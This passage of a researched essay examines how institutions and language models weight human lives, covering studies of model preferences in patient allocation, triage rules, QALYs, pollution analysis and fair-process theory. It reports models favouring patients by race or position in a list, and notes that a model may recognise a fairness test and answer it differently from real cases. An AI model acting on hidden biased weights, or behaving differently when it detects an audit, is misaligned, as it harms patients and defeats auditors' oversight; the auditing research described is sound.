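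The broad ranking of outcomes hardly changed between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96. Models generally preferred saving a life to receiving money, and receiving money to being in debt, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked debts higher when writing a Reddit post. The exchange rates between outcomes varied much more. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. This ratio was 1.69 for the smallest model and 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The exchange rate between money and a human life varied by a factor of 1.89.

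These numbers do not translate directly into lives. The median covers every kind of outcome, including gifts of money and animal rescues. Trhlik and colleagues also define an exchange rate as the ratio of two utilities, while Mazeika and colleagues compare numbers of people. In the example of countries P and Q, changing the gap between the two utilities by only 0.35 would double the number of lives.

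The orderings were also more stable in some models than in others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked outcomes about human life in different parts of the world almost identically in every context, with correlations of at least 0.96. For an Alibaba model, the correlation between two of the contexts was only 0.42. So a model can have a stable order of preference between groups without a stable weight.

Asking with no task at all, which researchers might hope would reveal a model's true weights, gave some of the most unusual rankings, second only to the Reddit post. It makes more sense to speak of a model's weights in a particular use than of its weights in general.

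The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* is a newer set of rankings that covers Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and other 2026 models. It ranks named people, companies and countries by asking models, for example, which of two people they trust more to do the right thing, or which of two countries should gain influence. None of the questions is about saving lives. A country's low rank may reflect its government's conduct, and does not mean that the model values its citizens' lives less.

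### Patients with the same need

Gandhi and Balas (2026), in *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, compared individual patients instead of numbers of lives. On one day in October 2025, they asked a GPT-5 chat model 30,618 times to choose between two patients. The patients were competing for services such as home monitoring or a faster specialist appointment, so no life directly depended on the answer. The researchers told the model that both patients had the same need, prognosis and expected benefit, but varied their age, race, gender, occupation and four other traits. From the answers, they estimated how often the model would choose each kind of patient over someone who differed in only one trait.

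| Patient | Compared with | Estimated share of choices won |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | White | 80.7% |
| Black | White | 66.3% |
| Asian | White | 62.8% |
| Major donor to the hospital | non-donor | 32.0% |
| Friend of a hospital leader | no connection | 30.6% |
| High-status professional | hourly or service worker | 30.5% |

GPT-5 also ranked White people last in the October 2025 rerun, so two quite different methods produced a bias in the same direction. The sizes of the two effects can't be compared because, as with the Moral Machine, the share of choices favoring a group doesn't measure how much weight each person's life gets.

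The model did not distinguish significantly between patients aged 30 and 60. It treated 90-year-olds differently from 60-year-olds, but age had less influence than race or occupation.

The order of the patients also had a large effect, as the model chose the first one listed 76.6 per cent of the time. Gandhi and Balas corrected for this in their estimates, but if a hospital using the model always listed patients alphabetically, those with names early in the alphabet would have a considerable advantage.

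In *Same Facts, Different Updates*, Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026) found that seeing its own earlier answer can also affect how a model prioritises patients. They asked four models how strongly to prioritise each of two patients, who would both gain about 20 QALYs if treatment worked. The chance of success was 85 per cent for one and 82.5 per cent for the other. They then added a sentence about a social trait, such as the second patient being older or from a poorer background, and asked again. The model could see its first answer in only one of the two versions of the test.

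Whether the model could see its first answer changed the effect of the added sentence in 16 of 32 combinations of model and trait. In most of the 16, the second patient gained more when the model could see that answer, but for DeepSeek V4 Flash the opposite was usually true. Gibson and colleagues made this comparison only for scheduling decisions in which both patients would eventually be treated. Income, race and caring for relatives produced the largest shifts, rather than age. The results suggest that an engineer who decides how much of a conversation to keep may unknowingly change who gets priority.

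### Kidneys, triage and crashes

Age had much more influence in tests about donor kidneys. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 on several sets of choices that researchers had earlier given to people. One set used the eight patients from the kidney exchange survey, who differed in age, drinking and health. People had generally put age before drinking, but many models put drinking first. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, regardless of health or drinking.

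That behaviour is more rigid than a weight on youth, which a large enough advantage in health could still outweigh. In the DeepSeek models' choices, nothing the researchers varied could make up for being old.

The models also almost never tossed a coin to choose between patients, whereas people given that option used it across most of the cases. People went against the majority's choice 17 per cent of the time, compared with between 0.2 and about 6 per cent for the models. Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller models on decisions by 132 people. The model that improved most went from predicting 58 per cent of their choices to 77 per cent. The retrained models did begin to toss coins, but mostly in cases where people had not.

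Other researchers compare models with official rules, which avoids treating popular opinion as the right answer. *Medical triage as an AI ethics benchmark* describes a test built from the triage systems that doctors already use. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* mentions earlier results in which commercial models such as ChatGPT and Claude tended to give patients more care than the rules required. This can do harm when beds are scarce, because an unnecessary admission can leave another patient without a bed.

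Researchers usually compare language models' choices in driverless-car dilemmas with those of Moral Machine respondents. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models come steadily closer to the respondents' preferences, and calls this improved alignment. But the respondents strongly favoured the young, so a closer match can mean a stronger age weight, and a model that matched them perfectly would break the German rule against weighting people by personal characteristics.

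*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that models often refused at first to answer the Moral Machine's dilemmas because of their safety training. A refusal may be the answer the developer wanted, but a test that permits only "A" or "B" cannot record it. An AI system driving a car with failed brakes can't refuse either, because staying on course is also a choice.

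None of these patient studies included disability among its traits, though much of the law on triage and QALYs centres on it. Disability would also be harder to test than race. A researcher can tell a model that two patients have the same prognosis, but the model might still lower its estimate of the prognosis for a patient who uses a wheelchair, as German judges feared doctors would.

### What developers have promised

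OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for how their models should behave. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI told its models to apply consistent standards to similar cases and not to discriminate by demographic details or protected traits. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models lists equal and fair treatment of all individuals and the protection of vulnerable groups among the values Claude should weigh. Neither document contained a formula for choosing between two people's lives.

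GPT-5 prefers Indigenous patients to White patients with the same need, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's rule. Anthropic's two values can conflict. Before describing their results, Gandhi and Balas suggested that training a model not to discriminate could lead it to penalise people who seem privileged. If that happened, the preference is a side effect of a reasonable aim, and the developer may not have known about it.

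### Whether to make the weights equal on purpose

There is a strong case for deliberately making models value lives equally regardless of race, religion or nationality. A developer that does nothing still releases a model with preferences, and nobody has defended the specific preferences these tests found. When surveys about driverless cars let people choose equal treatment, nearly all respondents chose to treat women and men equally.

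A health service could openly adopt a policy of putting Indigenous patients first, and defend it on the grounds that they have often received worse care. But the GPT-5 chat model was given a prompt in which need and benefit were the same for all patients, and a patient who lost a place would have had no way of knowing that race had counted.

Giving every person equal weight would not settle how a model should treat age, because the developer or the hospital would still have to choose between counting lives and counting life-years. An instruction to treat people equally is even vaguer, since it could mean equal weights, equal chances or equal shares. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) found that language models put equal distribution of resources ahead of benefit to patients.

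Training for equality can also go wrong. A model trained to give balanced answers to questions about Nigerians and Americans might still favour one group when it ranks real cases. Training that discourages any mention of age could remove medical information that a doctor would want. Developers should aim for a model that ignores a trait when it is irrelevant and, if the law allows, uses it when it changes the prognosis.

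### How an outsider could check

Gandhi and Balas propose that a decision should not change if only an irrelevant trait changes. An auditor can test this by giving a model the same two-patient case many times, swapping the trait between the patients and putting each of them first half the time. About 400 answers are enough to estimate how often the model chooses each patient to within 5 percentage points, while an estimate within 1 point takes almost 10,000.

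A test of this kind detects favouritism but does not measure a weight. An auditor can measure the weight by also varying the benefit. Suppose a model chooses a White patient with a 0.72 chance of survival as often as a Black patient with a 0.60 chance. If survival would be worth the same to both, the model is giving the Black patient a person weight 1.2 times the White patient's (0.72 divided by 0.60). This follows from the scoring rule and needs no assumption about how utility rises with the number of people.

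The auditor should run these tests with the instructions, records and reasoning settings that the hospital will actually use, because each can change the result. Real notes often reveal race or age indirectly, through a name, an address or a list of past illnesses, so the test cases should too. A model may also recognise an obvious fairness test and answer it differently from a real case, a problem that Gibson and colleagues connect with their own results. Checking a sample of decisions from ordinary use would help, though no two real patients differ in only one trait.

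Ties need a separate check. A model with equal weights should favour neither of two equivalent patients, but the GPT-5 chat model usually chose whichever was listed first. A hospital can fix this by randomising the order or by using ordinary software to choose between the patients at random.

An audit also applies only to the model version the auditor tested. Gandhi and Balas used a model name that OpenAI can redirect to a newer version, so another team using the same name later may not be testing the same model. A hospital that relies on an audit would have to keep the model fixed and repeat the tests whenever the developer updates it or someone rewrites the instructions.

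## Who set the weights, and whether it was better to state them

Experts and officials chose most of the weights in the eight cases, and the pressure to change them usually came from outside.

| Case and decision | Where the weight entered | Who chose it | Published? | Who challenged it | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US air pollution: what cleaner air is worth | A factor of 0.63 for older people | EPA analysts, using a British survey | Yes | Older people and environmental groups | One value at all ages, though some later analyses counted life-years |
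| Disease burden: which diseases do most harm | An age curve that peaked at 25 | Murray, after consulting health experts | Yes | Economists, including Anand and Hanson | Equal weight for every year of life |
| QALYs: which treatments to fund | Health scores that lower the value of years lived with a disability | Survey respondents set the scores; Oregon and NICE chose to use them | Yes | Disability groups, philosophers and US officials | Legal limits in the US; new scores in England |
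| Intensive care: who gets the last bed | Exclusions by age or disability, and long-term life expectancy | Medical societies and health officials | Usually | Disability groups | Chance of surviving the current illness; Germany has no valid federal statute |
| Donor livers: who gets the first offer | A five-year limit combined with predictions that use age | Advisers to NHS Blood and Transplant | The formula, but not its effect by age | Doctors and patient groups | No confirmed change; a review recommended one |
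| Driverless cars: whom to endanger | Possibly through predictions of injury | Parliament banned weights; manufacturers design the predictions | The ban | Legal scholars dispute what it covers | The ban remains |
| Public opinion: whom a car or kidney exchange should favour | Scores fitted to survey answers | Respondents, answering researchers' questions | Yes | Other researchers | Nothing, as both programs were demonstrations |
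| Language models: which patient or outcome to prefer | Training | Nobody, as far as anyone knows | No; outsiders estimated the weights | Researchers and a blogger | Newer models |

The EPA withdrew its age discount after eight months, and the designers of the DALY removed their age-weighting curve after 19 years. Counting life-years also favours the young, but less visibly. It outlasted the EPA's discount and remains part of the DALY. NICE's severity multipliers are explicit person weights but have also survived, perhaps because they favour patients with a poor outlook.

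The cases differ most in whether officials were planning for statistical lives or choosing between identified people. When the EPA dropped the senior discount, no particular person was worse off. The estimated benefits of cleaner air went up, and a stricter rule would have protected both young and old, at the expense of power companies and their customers. A hospital with one free bed that drops its age limit must still turn someone away on other grounds, so the triage plans, unlike the pollution analysis, needed a replacement criterion.

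The senior discount angered the public even though nobody could name a person it would harm, because older Americans knew that it applied to them. Doctors, who know their patients, can find it hard to apply rules they agree with. The Norwegian doctors interviewed for *Rationing cancer treatment* all supported setting priorities by explicit criteria, but they worried about the patient in front of them and distrusted the centralised process.

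### Whether scarcity forces a weight

Scarcity does not always force a choice, and not every choice implies a weight. People who argue for stating weights often assume otherwise, and conclude that an institution may as well write the weight down.

In *Tragic Choices* (1978), the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt distinguish first-order choices, about how much of a scarce good to provide, from second-order choices, about who gets it. Anyone who starts with one bed and two patients has skipped the first-order choice of how many beds to provide. Marmor and Blustein, in *Introduction to Rationing*, contrast a single organ that two patients need with a single mammography machine that patients must book a month ahead. They objected when commentators called Oregon's ranked list inevitable, because those commentators treated the state's Medicaid budget as fixed without asking whether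 Oregon could afford more.

American dialysis patients once faced both kinds of choice. In the early 1960s, a mostly lay committee in Seattle decided who would get the few available machines, using criteria such as candidates' jobs and church attendance. In 1972, Congress extended Medicare to nearly everyone with kidney failure, leaving little need for committees to ration dialysis. Patients still had to compete for transplants because Congress could not buy more donor kidneys.

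Even when resources really are scarce, a hospital can choose patients by lottery, without preferring anyone. The argument therefore applies only to institutions that rank people, which have weights whether or not they write them down.

### What critics could do with a published number

Once the EPA had published its weight of 0.63, critics could trace it to a survey whose author no longer defended it. Researchers in Edinburgh could calculate Transplant Benefit Scores for their own patients and find the difference between age groups. But researchers had to question GPT-5 thousands of times to learn which lives its answers favored.

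*Position* (2026) argues that explicit principles can be easier to contest than the norms a model learns from human feedback, the ratings people give its answers during training. Those norms reflect the preferences of whichever raters the budget covered, though a developer may describe them as the public's.

The comparison probably makes publication look better than it is, since nobody can study a hidden weight until someone uncovers it. Publishing a weight also doesn't guarantee that people will notice its effects. The five-year limit in the liver score was public, yet the study of its effect on younger patients appeared six years after the scheme began.

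### Outrage at the comparison itself

Some people object to any comparison that puts a value on a life. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) studied two kinds of comparison. A *taboo tradeoff* weighs a value that people hold sacred, such as a life, against an ordinary one, such as money. A *tragic tradeoff* weighs two sacred values against each other, as when a doctor can save only one of two patients.

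In the first experiment, student activists rated deals such as selling votes, organs or adoption rights at 4.48 on a seven-point outrage scale, and routine purchases such as food at 2.68. Libertarians showed hardly any annoyance at either.

In the second experiment, 228 people read about a hospital director called Robert. In the tragic version, Robert had one liver available and could save either Johnny, who was five, or an equally ill six-year-old boy. In the taboo version, he could save Johnny for $1 million or spend the money on equipment and salaries. The researchers also varied whether he decided quickly or after long thought.

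| What Robert did | Outrage if he decided quickly | Outrage if he thought for a long time |
|---|---|---|
| Spent the money on the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Spent the money on Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Gave the liver to the other boy | 4.31 | 3.33 |
| Gave the liver to Johnny | 4.43 | 3.05 |

Taking a long time to decide more than doubled the outrage at Robert for saving Johnny when the alternative was saving money, but reduced it when the alternative was saving another child. An official who publishes a careful analysis of what a life is worth may therefore lose public support even if the analysis reaches the popular answer, which gives officials a reason to keep such analyses private.

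The results don't show how people would react to a person weight. The two boys were almost the same age and equally ill, so participants never judged a rule that preferred one patient for a personal characteristic. People who protested against the EPA's figures attacked the discount for age, so their anger probably wasn't only about pricing lives.

In two further experiments, which come closer to the problem of prediction, people committed to racial equality were the least willing to use statistics about racial groups and the angriest at those who did. A survival model that includes age also relies partly on group statistics to make predictions about individuals, and some people may reject it for that reason even if it is accurate. But Tetlock and colleagues tested race, and people may feel differently about age.

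### Insult, false precision and bans

A published weight can insult the people it ranks low, including many whom the rule will never affect. Even mild wording may cause offence. In 2020 critics called the Italian intensive-care guidance ageist because it stated that an age limit "may ultimately need to be set", according to *Guidelines and clinical priority setting during the COVID-19 pandemic*. An official number can also spread to other uses, as the senior discount did when the EPA used it for snowmobiles.

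Hiding the weight would spare people the insult, but they would still have lower priority. The insult is therefore a better reason to remove the weight than to hide it.

Readers may also think a number, such as the EPA's 0.63 or a liver score with five decimal places, is more exact than it is. An agency can deal with this by publishing a range or treating people with similar scores as tied.

The most worrying objection is that openness leads to a ban, after which officials go on weighing people without saying so. In an essay for Time during the Covid-19 pandemic, Bobbitt reported that a hospital in Paterson, New Jersey, and Elmhurst Hospital in New York both withdrew their triage protocols when they became public. Individual doctors then have to decide, and Bobbitt feared that doctors who each do their best for their own patients can together produce large inequalities by wealth and race.

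It is hard to know how often this happens, because doctors rarely record such reasoning. Critics of the US limits on QALYs make the same complaint about insurers and state officials. But people can still examine some of the weighing that survived the bans. After US states stopped using long-term life expectancy and the German parliament told doctors to ignore age, anyone could still ask how a hospital predicted short-term survival.

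Together, the objections give a public body good reasons to think hard before it assigns anyone a lower number, but they do little to justify hiding how it ranks people if it already does so. Bobbitt also argues on constitutional grounds that a state that uses coercion owes the public a justification.

### Why societies keep changing the method

Calabresi and Bobbitt expected societies to keep changing their methods of allocation. *Fair allocation systems* (2022) lists the four methods in their book: markets, politically accountable bodies, lotteries and custom, which is an attitude that can influence the other three. As Kirkus Reviews summarised the argument in 1978, each method proves untenable, so societies adopt a mixture. People then challenge the mixture for neglecting some value, and later challenge the resulting reform too.

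In his essay, Bobbitt argued that no method of allocating treatment lasts, because each protects some values and degrades others, and a society may later try to restore the ones it has neglected. A market puts a price on something people call priceless. A lottery discards what doctors know about patients' chances. Treating patients in order of arrival penalises those without a doctor or insurance. Some societies disguise the choice instead, but Bobbitt doubted that this could work for long when researchers would collect so much data about the pandemic.

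US air pollution policy fits this pattern fairly well. The EPA used an explicit age factor, then one value for everyone, then life-years, and then no money value for some of the main pollutants. The DALY fits less well, since its designers dropped the age weights and have not brought them back. The theory is also hard to refute, because it is compatible with almost any sequence of reforms and doesn't predict when the next one will come.

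It does suggest a practical option, alternating between protocols on purpose. Bobbitt proposed putting several protocols in a random sequence so that no single value always loses. *Tragic Choices and Moral Compromise* applies the book's ideas to donor kidneys, where waiting time competes with how long a transplant will last, and recommends compromise instead of the vague idea of "balancing" the two. Alternating would be easy to program, but two similar patients could get different treatment because they fell ill in different weeks.

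### Lotteries and rules that refuse to rank

The philosophical case for a lottery, which Jain and colleagues take from John Broome, depends on what a person is owed. If a hospital only adds up benefits, it owes nothing more to the patient who loses. If both patients had a claim to the organ, the loser's claim remains unmet, and a real chance of winning is the closest substitute for the organ itself. In their weighted lottery, the chance in each draw is:

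chance of being chosen = strength of the person's claim / total strength of all remaining claims

Suppose three patients need one intensive-care bed and have survival chances of 0.60, 0.58 and 0.55. If those chances measure the strength of their claims, a lottery weighted by claim gives them the bed with probabilities of about 35, 34 and 32 per cent. The lottery saves 0.577 lives on average, compared with 0.60 if the hospital always picks the patient most likely to survive. With two patients whose chances are 0.9 and 0.3, the loss rises to 0.15 lives, half the loss from tossing a fair coin.

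Repeated decisions strengthen the case for a lottery. A patient who ranks narrowly second for three livers in a row gets none. With a 45 per cent chance in each of three independent draws, the same patient would have a 17 per cent chance of missing all three. Jain and colleagues add that the strength of a claim may depend on past unfairness, because people who had poor access to health care often have shorter predicted lives.

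Bobbitt's complaint that lotteries are "anti-scientific" applies to a draw with equal chances, but much less to a weighted one. A weighted lottery needs a measure of each patient's claim, so a hospital that wants to avoid stating any weight has to use equal chances, perhaps after excluding patients whom treatment can't help. That would be hard to defend to the family of a patient with a 0.9 chance of benefiting who lost to one with a 0.3 chance.

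### Conditions for a fair process

The philosopher Norman Daniels came to think that people would never agree on detailed principles for rationing health care. In *Accountability for reasonableness* (2000), he observes that several countries had set up national commissions to write such principles, but the principles were too general to settle real disputes. Reasonable people can disagree about how much priority to give the worst off. He concluded that they might still agree on a fair process.

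Daniels and Sabin (2008), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, an update written with the psychiatrist James Sabin, give four conditions:

- Publicity: decision-makers reveal the grounds for their decisions.
- Relevance: they rely on reasons that the people concerned can accept as relevant.
- Revision: they can change a decision in response to new evidence or arguments.
- Enforcement: someone makes sure that they meet the other three conditions.

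*NICE's social value judgements about equity in health* calls NICE a pioneering example. The UK liver scheme only partly meets the conditions. NHS Blood and Transplant publishes its policy and has revised the formula, but patients could not appeal against their priority as of the 2025 review, which recommended letting them do so. The preferences researchers found in language models fail the publicity condition completely, because the developers gave no reasons for them and may not have known about them.

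Daniels presents the approach as a middle way between explicit and implicit rationing. A committee can work out its reasons as it considers real cases, without stating its principles in advance. Someone programming a fixed scoring rule largely lacks that flexibility, because the programmer must set the weights before the first case arrives.

Badano (2017), in *If You're a Rawlsian, How Come You're So Close to Utilitarianism*, thinks the relevance condition rules out too little. Almost any consideration has some relevance to "value for money", so an agency can give great importance to the total amount of health it produces. Suppose the same money could gain 0.1 QALYs for each of 200 people or 15 QALYs for one person. Helping the 200 produces more health in total, 20 QALYs against 15, but Badano objects to asking one person to give up so much for a group in which nobody gains much. Badano also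 argues that treating interests impartially is not the same as treating people as separate individuals, so a defender can't meet the objection by replying that everyone's health counts equally in the sum.

The paper's other criticism is that decision-makers must settle conflicts between the relevant reasons by intuition, which custom and lobbying can influence without anyone noticing. A stated weight answers this criticism fairly well because it sets the balance openly, but it doesn't answer the objection to adding up benefits across people.

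### Who could claim the authority

Legislatures have the best claim to decide which characteristics may count at all, because they debate in public and voters can remove their members. But they are poorly suited to choosing between a multiplier of 1.2 and one of 1.7, and they often leave important words undefined, as the German parliament did with "personal characteristics". Majorities can also vote for discrimination, so courts have to limit what legislators may do.

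Agencies can set numbers and revise them as evidence changes. Their authority comes from a legislature, and it weakens as they move from measuring benefits to deciding whose benefits matter more. NICE consults the public, but its decisions ultimately reflect the values that its unelected board endorses.

Doctors know the most about a patient's chances, but medical training doesn't prepare them to decide whether a 30-year-old should come before a 70-year-old. They also disagree with one another. Adding a single outsider may not be enough. Daniels discusses a heart-disease committee whose one lay member was less effective than the three on a cancer committee.

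Developers have the weakest claim to set the weights, although they often do so by default. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, distinguishes alignment, whether a system pursues the right objectives safely, from legitimacy, whether the people it governs accept anyone's right to set those objectives. A company can write a constitution for its model, hear appeals and give reasons, much as Meta did for its social networks when it created a court-like Oversight Board. Abiri argues that such procedures can justify how a company applies its rules, but not its power to make them. Abiri proposes that recognised public institutions set the important rules, in terms people understand, with an impartial review that can correct both the decision and the rule.

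Abiri defines legitimacy by what people believe, so a weight that treats some people unjustly could still count as legitimate if the public accepts it. *Position* points out that even a legitimate process can produce bad norms.

Users should be able to choose tradeoffs for themselves but not for others. A patient may prefer a shorter life with less pain, and software should respect that. But a car owner who sets the car to protect its passengers puts pedestrians at risk without asking them.

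The people a rule affects have a strong claim to be heard, but they rarely agree, because moving one patient up a waiting list moves another down. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats an AI system as a social choice function, a rule that turns many people's preferences into one decision. On this view, the public should help shape the system's objectives and design as well as supply data. That would improve on surveys like the Moral Machine, in which researchers chose the questions and decided how to average the answers.

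### When one program makes every choice

If every hospital uses the same program, its mistakes affect patients everywhere, but a single update can correct them everywhere, as happened after the accidental change to the UK liver scheme in 2019.

Philosophers disagree about whether such uniformity is unfair in itself. According to *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman think an arbitrary decision by one employer is not in itself a moral problem. They worry about an "algorithmic leviathan", a system that makes the same judgement across much of a sector, so that a rejected person has nowhere else to go. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) doubts that using a single algorithm makes such exclusion more likely, but accepts a different argument for variety, that people learn more when several equally good algorithms are in use.

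The liver scheme gives some support to both arguments for variety. Patients who rank low on the score may still get one of the livers that hospitals allocate themselves. Because the score applied nationally from the start, no hospitals kept the old method for comparison.

Automation also removes the person who might hesitate. In the experiment with two boys and one liver, people were angrier at Robert when he decided quickly, whichever boy he saved. Tetlock and colleagues did not test whether people would judge a machine's instant choice the same way, or would give its designers credit for having thought about the rule for months.

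*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) suggests filling the gap with AI agents that represent the public. Developers would train them on structured records of people's values, and the agents would extend those values to new situations faster than any poll could and give reasons that people could audit. The paper leaves open how such agents could stay legitimate when they act too fast for human oversight. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) warns of "values laundering", in which an AI system settles a political question and the answer passes for a technical result. It proposes that AI systems set out the tradeoffs, including who wins and who loses, and leave the decision to democratic institutions.

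*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) supports that division with an analogy. Even if an AI could predict an election perfectly, its prediction would not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. The paper is about research priorities, and it would allow people to delegate routine choices if they keep control of the standards. The analogy seems at least as strong for person weights, because even an accurate forecast of what the public would choose gives the people harmed by a rule no chance to argue against it.

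They need that chance before the program runs, because an appeal afterwards may come too late. A liver patient who wins an appeal can move up the list for the next organ, but if a car has already hit a pedestrian, an appeal can change the software only for other people.
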